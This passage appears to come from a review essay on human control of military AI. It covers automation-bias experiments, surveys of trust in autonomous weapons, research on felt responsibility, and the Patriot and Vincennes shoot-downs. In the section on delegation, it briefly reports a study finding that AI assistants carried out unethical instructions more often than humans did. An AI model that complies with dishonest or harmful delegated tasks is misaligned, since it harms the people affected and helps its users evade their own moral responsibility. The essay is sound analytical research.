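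The labels may still have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four separate analyses, one for each combination of setting and image resolution. In the sharper cabin clips, the published estimates imply that when the stranger held a camera, trainees were right about 27% of the time with false labels and 29% with correct ones. By a rough calculation, though, the true figure with correct labels could be anywhere from 17% to 46%. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if correct labels had raised the figure to about 50%. An effect that large would be remarkable, and a much smaller one would probably still be useful to an army.

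The same estimates show that trainees usually shot the person holding a camera in the cabin clips, which is more worrying than the effect of the labels. Averaged over clothing and labels, trainees made the right choice in about 93% of the sharper clips with a rifle but only 29% of those with a camera, so they shot the person with the camera about 70% of the time. In the blurrier clips, they did so about 86% of the time. Dobos and colleagues report that the camera made correct decisions much less likely, but they say little about what this means for the person holding it.

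They suggest that trainees ignored the labels because they were confident in what they could see. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer official report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, also limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators trust their own eyes. This fits the clips with a phone or gun, where trainees were right at least 85% of the time, so there were few mistakes for a label to correct. In the cabin clips with a camera, trainees may have been just as confident, but they were usually wrong, and believing a correct label could have saved the person's life.

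The trainees had little reason to believe the labels, however. The briefing warned them that labels could be inaccurate, and half of the labelled versions had false labels, so a trainee who worked this out would have been right to ignore them all. Dobos and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may have encouraged distrust, but they could not measure its effect because every participant received it.

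In the blurrier cabin clips, trainees did somewhat worse without labels than with them, a difference that came close to statistical significance. But they did no better with correct labels than with false ones, so the content of the labels can't have helped them much. The boxes may have drawn their attention to the object in the person's hands, or the difference may be due to chance, since it was one of eight such estimates.

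### Why soldiers and civilians gave different results

Part of the apparent difference comes from how researchers count errors. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people reversed their answer when the robot disagreed, whereas the West Point percentages cover rounds with and without disagreement. A fairer comparison is how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice. By the estimates above, cadets did so about 10% of the time and civilians of similar age about 35%. The students in the first robot experiment did so about 53% of the time. The kind of task or civilian therefore also matters, but a large gap remains between cadets and civilians who did the same task.

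The Israeli and Australian results do not fit on this scale. The Israeli study compared approval of strikes from two sources, and the Australian one compared the decisions people made with different labels. Neither had a civilian comparison group, so the West Point experiment provides the only direct comparison of military and civilian participants of the three. Together, the experiments do not yet show that soldiers in general resist machines better than civilians do.

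Reversal rates in the robot study may have been high because the evidence was unclear: participants had to rely on a fading memory of a symbol. Researchers have varied the clarity of the evidence in two of the other tasks. In the nine-country survey, civilians switched slightly more after AI advice when one feature of the aircraft was hidden. In the Australian study, labels had no significant effect in sharp or blurry clips, though the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants in both tasks could still see some evidence for themselves, and nobody seems to have given soldiers a task like the robot study's, in which they could not check the evidence at all.

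To test whether high stakes make people more cautious about machines, the Israeli researchers varied the expected harm to civilians. Participants became more wary of the AI as the harm increased. But stakes cannot explain the West Point result, because cadets and civilians did the same harmless exercise. Participants in the robot study also deferred despite sensing that the stakes were grave.

Warnings alone do not explain much either. Civilians usually followed the robot even though it told them it could make mistakes, a warning similar to the one in the Australian briefing. In the non-military experiment on images, a warning made little difference at first. Cadets responded more strongly to information about whether an adviser had completed its training. They may be more used to taking such statements seriously, but no experiment has given the same warning to some soldiers and withheld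 it from others.

Soldiers may also behave more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. Another reader commenting on Schneier's post raised this about the Israeli study, citing reports from Gaza that operators approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. General caution would not explain the gap between AI and human analysts, because it should have made participants stricter with both. But Israeli personnel may have known that AI targeting was controversial and wanted to show that they did not rubber-stamp it. The experiments cannot rule this out. An army could check by comparing approval rates in an announced study with those in its ordinary logs.

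Experience with a particular system might also affect how alert people are to its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The West Point and Australian participants spent only minutes with software that was wrong about half the time. An analyst who has seen a system identify hundreds of targets correctly may be much less alert, even after doing well in a short experiment. Kahn and colleagues call for tests on mid-career officers and on sergeants, who may differ from cadets in age, training and experience.

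They also point out that an army can rely too much on AI even if no individual operator is biased. If standing procedures require officers to accept the software's recommendations, officers who follow the rules will approve its mistakes. An experiment with one person at a screen cannot detect this, because nobody gives that person orders or a quota of targets. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams instead.

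The results might reverse if the weapon attacked unless someone stopped it. The Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes proposed by an AI, and because a strike needed their approval, reluctance prevented an attack. With a veto, an officer who felt uneasy but did nothing would let the attack go ahead. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for the same harm caused by action. If officers judge themselves the same way, some who would refuse to approve a doubtful strike might still fail to veto it. Researchers could test this by giving soldiers the same recommendations and time limit under both arrangements and counting how many bad strikes go ahead in each.

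## Surveys of trust and studies of felt responsibility

Questionnaires can reach senior officers or thousands of citizens because they don't require a simulator or soldiers with time to use it, as an experiment on vetoes would. They can also cover weapons that attack by themselves, which the experiments on advice never did.

### Officers at the US war colleges

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, ran the survey in October 2023. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge a series of imaginary systems whose attributes a computer picks at random.

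Suppose the systems differ only in how autonomous and how precise they are. The computer picks the two attributes independently, so the fully autonomous systems are, on average, as precise as the others. If officers trust them less, precision cannot be the reason. The effect of full autonomy is the average rating of the fully autonomous systems minus the average rating of those with some baseline level of autonomy. The same subtraction works for every attribute, so a short survey can estimate many effects at once.

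Lushenko varied nine attributes: the platform (ground, air or space), the purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, friendly lives saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Each officer read nine scenarios in which US Army forces used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko writes that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings. He calls them a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. He then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, which gave these effects:

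| Change in the imaginary system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of some human control | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |

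The platform and the other adopters made no clear difference, even when the other adopter was China or Russia.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust more than three times as much as full autonomy did. But the officers read how many civilians had died before they rated their trust, whereas a real officer has to decide whether to trust a weapon before knowing what it will do. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A weapon that kills many civilians in every battle is predictable, but few officers would say they trusted it. The ratings therefore probably reflect approval of the results as well as confidence in the weapon.

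Trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, compared with 0.68 for systems under partial human control. On the original scale, 0.59 is about 3.4, slightly more trusting than neutral. That average includes harmless jobs such as relaying communications, and Lushenko estimates that trust drops by 0.12 when full autonomy is combined with strikes. One officer wanted strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" to be more than 95% accurate, which could still mean errors on nearly 50 of every 1,000 targets.

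Systems under American and international regulation scored almost the same (0.66 and 0.67), although Lushenko stresses international oversight. Officers seem to have cared much more about whether the technology was regulated than about who regulated it.

He also presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to use force at all. But the scenarios described army technology in a war that had already begun, so the results are better evidence about weapons than about AI that advises on strategy. The scenarios also do not distinguish an operator who must approve each attack from one who can only stop it, since both would count as partial human control.

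Officers may also have to use systems they do not trust. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that this distrust had to be weighed against AI's large part in the future. Lushenko notes that officers may have no choice if politicians and superiors tell them to adopt it. His survey cannot show how often officers would approve a system they distrusted, because he asked only about trust and defined it to include the decision to use a system. A future survey could ask about trust and approval separately.

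In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They also accepted higher rates of target misidentification, particularly from systems that contributed most to the mission. This is uncomfortable because junior officers are more likely than war-college graduates to operate these systems.

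### What the public accepts

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses, and support was lowest for a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

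The averages below are for the three lethal uses in five of the countries. The last column gives average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Identifies targets for air strikes | Suggests attacks during combat | Destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
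| Britain | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. With the midpoint at 4, only British respondents on balance opposed the autonomous system. Yet respondents in all five countries agreed strongly with a principle that such a system would violate.

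The survey's wording probably explains much of this. It described an "AI-controlled defence system" that destroys "enemy units" and did not mention people, so some respondents may have pictured a gun shooting down missiles. Many people also had no settled view. About 22% of Americans and 33% of the French gave the autonomous system no rating.

The decline in support from left to right is weaker evidence about autonomy than Lushenko's results, because the uses also differ in other ways. Suggesting an attack, for example, is a different task from carrying one out. None of the six uses involved a weapon whose attacks a person could veto, so the survey does not show whether the public would consider a veto sufficient control.

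People who thought AI would benefit society were the most likely to support its military use, followed by those who were readier to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous killing hardly predicted support for the six uses combined, but it did predict opposition to the autonomous lethal system. The researchers expect this link would have been stronger if the survey had described an offensive weapon. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. If so, warnings about the power of military AI could increase support for building it.

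### Accidents, accountability and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be held responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. In June 2022, they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander was about to attack a suspected training camp in a village, and respondents chose between a drone flown by a human pilot and one that would select its own target.

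With no further information, 7% of respondents chose the autonomous drone over the piloted one. When they read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When they read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold. Calculated roughly from those odds, support rose from 7% to about 13% and then to around 60%. A much larger safety advantage added little, so a substantial minority still preferred the human pilot.

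In a separate survey, 300 people who received no information about risk put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Much of the public's aversion therefore seems to come from a belief that autonomous drones are less accurate, which better technology could change. But people who thought the risks were equal still tended to choose the piloted drone.

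These respondents had to accept the error rates as given. In a real war, the figures would come from the army or the manufacturer, and critics would dispute them. Respondents also had to choose one of the drones and could not call off the strike, so their answers show which drone they preferred but not whether they wanted an army to have it.

To test the second objection, the researchers told one group that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not make people significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone. Each group had about 195 people, enough to reliably detect a rise from 13% to about 24%, but not a much smaller one. The promise of accountability applied whichever drone carried out the strike, so it may have reassured people equally about both.

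In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. Neither belief predicted which drone people preferred.

The evidence on dignity is mixed. People who scored higher on a measure of concern for dignity, based partly on their reaction to an imaginary machine for executing prisoners, were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set this concern aside when that drone was less likely to hit civilians. In the larger survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a computer and by a remote pilot, although 41% considered the computer less ethical. Philosophers and campaigners often object to killing by machine in terms of dignity, but ordinary people may object to it without thinking in those terms.

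### What stated trust says about behaviour

Lushenko argues that his results contradict the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers judge machines critically when answering a questionnaire, but the claim is about their behaviour at a console, where they may have a few seconds and no figure for the system's precision. An officer could sincerely demand 95% accuracy and still approve a wrong target because nothing on the screen indicated a problem.

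People's stated views seem to have some connection with their behaviour. The West Point cadets in the aircraft-identification task thought less of AI's accuracy than civilians did and followed wrong advice less often. In the experiment on a friend-or-foe aid, people who trusted the aid more also relied on it more. But in the nine-country aircraft survey, attitudes and background explained only about 1% of the variation in whether people switched in a given round. Surveys may help an army predict which groups will be wary of a system, but they are of little use for predicting whether a particular operator will catch a particular error.

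Lushenko's finding that cadets trusted AI more than senior officers did is compatible with the West Point result, because the two studies used different comparison groups and different cadets. Researchers would have to give the survey and the task to the same people to find out whether cadets who trust AI more make worse operators.

### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, who ran the missile and drone simulators, proposed that a machine can act as a moral buffer. An operator who kills by accepting a recommendation on a screen may feel that the computer made the decision, and so feel less responsible for the result. Such an operator might then check less carefully or accept more harm. There is more support for the claim that machines reduce people's sense of responsibility than for the claim that this changes what they do.

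The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes many studies in which automation weakens it. People's own reports of agency can be biased because they like to take credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones, so researchers often use an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

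Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, adapted this method for 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators watching a radar screen. If they spared an enemy, five allies would die, but attacking one could kill allies nearby. The cadets worked alone, with processed information, or with a recommendation, so the machine did no more than advise them. For evidence on greater automation, the researchers cite a flight simulation by Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012), in which participants' sense of agency fell as automation increased.

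*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's later experiment, in which 36 Belgian cadets and officers decided whether to launch drone attacks, with or without advice from an AI. In some scenarios the right choice was obvious. In others, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. They then saw the outcome and directly rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

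Participants rated their responsibility at 75 on average without AI advice and 69 with it. The average was slightly lower with 4 seconds (71) than with 15 (73), mainly because of the morally difficult scenarios. These differences were statistically significant but small. Six points is 3% of the scale, and participants still felt largely responsible.

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so affect their decisions. In their analysis of the attacks, the only effect they report is that of scenario type. Participants attacked in 96% of the clear-cut cases for attacking, 60% of the difficult cases and 2% of the cases where they should have held fire. They also do not report how often participants followed wrong advice. The experiment therefore supports the first part of the moral buffer hypothesis, but not the second.

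A small drop in felt responsibility may not be a moral failing, because someone who uses good advice has contributed less to the decision. In Douer and Meyer's experiment on aided classification, people's sense of their own contribution roughly tracked what they had contributed. A human adviser might have lowered felt responsibility just as much. It would be more worrying if operators felt less responsible even when they had ignored the machine, or when they had ample time to check it and chose not to.

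The choice between attacking and holding fire is also starker than many real ones. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, criticises earlier experiments for offering only two options. An officer who feels uneasy about a strike may be able to wait, ask for another look or choose a smaller weapon. If a machine weakened officers' sense of responsibility, they might first do these things less often, which a count of attacks would miss.

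### Responsibility in a chain of command

Soldiers can feel distant from the consequences of their acts even when no machine is involved. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) let participants give another person painful electric shocks for money, either by choice or on an experimenter's orders. Civilian students had a weaker sense of agency when following orders, as measured by their estimates of the delay between an action and its effect. Junior cadets showed no such drop, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely.

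A second study compared junior cadets, senior cadets and privates, with about 30 people in each group. Senior cadets, like the civilians, felt more agency when choosing than when obeying. Privates and junior cadets again showed no such difference. Officer training may therefore strengthen the sense of agency, which would matter for how armies prepare people to supervise weapons. But the researchers did not follow the same cadets over time, and senior and junior cadets did not differ significantly in their sense of agency when choosing freely. Selection alone probably does not explain the senior cadets' results, since the junior cadets who stayed in the military had a lower sense of agency than those who left.

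If privates already feel little agency, a machine might affect them less than it would a civilian, or it might weaken their sense of agency further. The Belgian drone experiment tested only cadets and officers, so it cannot settle this question.

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who delivered shocks and a victim who received them. Sense of agency fell in both the agents obeying orders and the commanders, which suggests that any responsibility a subordinate loses may not pass to the person in command. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon resembles somebody giving an order, but the machine that carries it out feels nothing. If the finding extends to machines, nobody may feel fully responsible for the attack.

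### Handing over the decision

Some evidence from civilian tasks supports the second part of the hypothesis, that people behave worse when a machine stands between them and the act. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, who acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to an AI. The AI also carried out unethical instructions more often than humans did. Delegating a task resembles activating an autonomous weapon more than it resembles receiving advice, because the person hands over the act itself.

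In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people could involve an AI in deciding how much money to give someone else, and those who did gave significantly less. People who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, which suggests that it let them keep money with less guilt, rather than that selfish people chose to use it. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it.

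Keeping money is very different from killing somebody. A soldier usually gains nothing personally from a mistaken attack and normally cannot choose whether to delegate the job to a machine. The result seems more relevant to commanders and officials who decide what to automate, because they might find it easier to authorise a strike that nobody on their side has to carry out.

### Whom the public blames

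People also tend to blame machines for mistakes when humans and machines work together, according to Lushenko, who cites earlier work and *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), a study by Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer of American attitudes to support, trust and blame. Operators do not necessarily receive less blame as weapons become more autonomous, because someone who hears about a mistaken strike can blame the weapon, the operator who failed to stop it and the general who bought it.

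The way researchers ask about blame can by itself reduce how much respondents assign to humans. Suppose one group divides 100 points of blame between an operator and a commander, while a second group can also give points to the machine. If the second group gives the machine 30, the humans' total has to fall from 100 to 70. Respondents who rate each party separately can blame the machine without blaming anyone else less. A good test would use separate ratings and compare an operator who approved a bad strike with one who failed to veto it.

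Blame can also move up the hierarchy. The officers in Lushenko's study tended to trust AI more if they favoured congressional approval for its use, although the estimate was uncertain. He suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. An officer's trust in a system could therefore depend partly on who will take the blame, and not only on how well the system works.

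### Felt responsibility, blame and the law

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor has four seconds to stop an autonomous weapon from firing at a lorry. The supervisor hesitates, the weapon fires, and it emerges that the lorry was carrying a family. The supervisor might feel guilty for years, or might feel that the machine was responsible. A questionnaire could measure how responsible the supervisor feels, but it would not show whether anyone could have recognised the family in four seconds.

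The public might blame the supervisor, as the one person who could have prevented the deaths, or it might blame the weapon. Public blame can end careers and governments, but it depends on whom people already distrust and what they have heard. They may never learn, for example, that the supervisor had only four seconds to intervene.

Legal responsibility depends on duties, knowledge and conduct, so it does not disappear because an operator feels detached. A court may find that the commander who chose the place and the time limit bears more of it than the supervisor. Caspar and colleagues found evidence that following orders can weaken the sense of agency, but they point out that soldiers have a duty to disobey illegal orders. Public intuition can still influence the law. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), courts often rely on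 common sense to decide who caused a harm, so jurors who see the machine as the cause may find it harder to see the commander as a cause too.

A remedy for one of these problems may therefore do nothing for another, or make it worse. An army could train supervisors to feel fully responsible for every attack, which might make them check more carefully. But if they still had only four seconds to check, they would feel guilty about deaths they had no real chance to prevent. Naming an accountable officer in advance might help a court, but it would not give supervisors more time, and in the drone survey it did not noticeably increase public support.

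## Accidents with automated air defences

Since the 1980s, crews have supervised air-defence weapons that can fire by themselves, so they provide the longest record of humans on the loop. People debating autonomous weapons often cite three accidents. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Only the F/A-18 case clearly involved a weapon that launched by itself. A person decided to fire at the airliner, and probably at the Tornado too.

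### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Patriot sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query but received no transponder reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard.

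The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

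The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the friendly aircraft around them. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon was firing by itself.

Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. According to the board's summary, which does not name the mode, the crew launched the missile, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. This account fits semi-automatic mode better. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also reports that a person confirmed the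 wrong target in some of the 2003 incidents.

A minute is a long time in air defence, but the crew had already made the obvious check. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but the Patriot crew might have died if the symbol had been correct. Their training also encouraged them to fire, because it taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had not focused on false alarms or on the weapons Iraq actually had.

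### The F/A-18

The account of the next shooting comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked for his help after the 2003 accidents.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Crews kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing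 the pilot.

The Patriot director was paying attention, unlike the drone-simulator participants who had probably missed a message, but either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. Commanders had in effect made using the launcher switch an approval to fire, and the director used it without intending to give that approval.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

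The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. If it had, this attempt to strengthen human control could have caused more deaths than the two accidents did.

### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

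Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

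In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage each engagement. The US Army came out of the war confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. Patriot had also failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the cause was a timing error in the software that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A human veto cannot prevent this kind of failure, because it can only stop the system from firing, and here the system did not fire.

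In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but the Army went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training. After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked the laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be. He also writes that American air defences had long been required to have "positive human control", which in practice could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

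Hawley would still keep automatic mode, because operators who insist on checking each ballistic missile could be overwhelmed if many arrive at once. He wants crews to learn from difficult cases so that they know when to trust the system and when to look more closely. By 2017, the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

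### What Aegis showed the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. If so, people overrode a machine that was right. But the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only the part about the climb. Its investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew told the captain:

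| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision |
| IFF code | Mode III, 6760 (civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III) | Mode II, 1100 (associated with Iranian F-14s) |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and nobody had advertised that it could; people assigned the labels. American ships had standing guidance to mark everything that took off from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and about three minutes after take-off, an operator on the Vincennes tagged the track as an F-14.

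That tag seems to have come from a separate IFF readout. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the readout's range setting did not follow the aircraft, so the operator kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. A colleague who queried the track again got only a Mode III reply, but the track remained tagged as an F-14.

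The error about altitude is harder to explain. Crew members warning the aircraft by radio had read out its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Then an operator whose console showed a steady climb began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Investigators thought the operator might have misread the console, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Their explanation was an informed guess, because they arrived after the hearings had closed.

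Rogers first heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and in practice had less than a minute to decide. He was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screens could not show live altitudes. The officer advising him on air threats could have seen on a console that the aircraft was climbing, but accepted the spoken reports. Nothing in the inquiry suggests that Rogers saw the correct altitude and disbelieved it. The crew trusted a misleading reading from one instrument and missed an accurate reading from another, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes the case well.

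The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. But *Machine Failing* argues that investigators often define software failure too narrowly, since software can meet its specification and still not give its users what they need. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seems to have seen this problem. He recommended putting vital information on the large screens and looking at ways to show there whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

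The officials disagreed about whether the crew's errors changed the outcome. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from Aegis. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any of the errors mattered much, because without them the aircraft would still have been a presumed enemy that was approaching a ship in combat and not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, the standing guidance mattered more than the F-14 tag, because it left the airliner's crew to show that their plane was harmless.

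The crew also had some reason to expect an airliner. F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from Bandar Abbas over the previous week, while airlines had scheduled departures at six different times that Sunday. The crew had a timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, and the gunfight and warnings of a holiday-weekend attack made a fighter seem more likely.

Rogers had to turn a key before the missiles could launch. The accident shows how a person can approve a terrible attack despite accurate data, but it is not an example of a supervisor failing to use a veto.

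### Patriot and Aegis crews compared

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army uses Patriot with how the US Navy uses Aegis. The two systems offer similar degrees of automation:

| What the system does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the operator | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks by itself | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
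| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires unless a person halts it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and the Army trained crews through rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and stressed the operators' responsibility. Kahn and colleagues conclude that these choices biased Army crews towards the machine and Navy crews towards human judgement.

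The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, but the evidence about the Navy is mixed. The same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response. That advice reflects doubt about the equipment but still favours shooting. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

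In an exercise two months before the accident, the Vincennes crew had told friendly aircraft from enemy ones mainly by using encrypted military IFF, which airliners do not carry. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they had practised recognising attackers more than harmless aircraft that looked like attackers.

Formal qualifications did not guarantee skill in either the US Navy or the US Army. The Vincennes left for the Gulf with the highest readiness ratings, but its captain had certified an air defence coordinator who had not finished the formal qualification for the post. Hawley writes that training in Patriot units concentrated on certifying crews for duty, and that readiness came to be judged by whether they had completed rote drills. He argues that this made the crews as bad at handling unusual situations as the software they were supposed to supervise.

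This evidence does not show which service's approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart, and the services faced different threats. Kahn and colleagues do not report how many engagements each service handled correctly, and the Navy shot down Flight 655 despite its emphasis on human judgement.

### What accident reports cannot show

The F/A-18 case showed that an officer could fire a missile by ordering crews to get ready, but not how common such failures are. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, or 18%. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% figure also covers only shots, so it leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly let pass and any mistaken engagements that they stopped.

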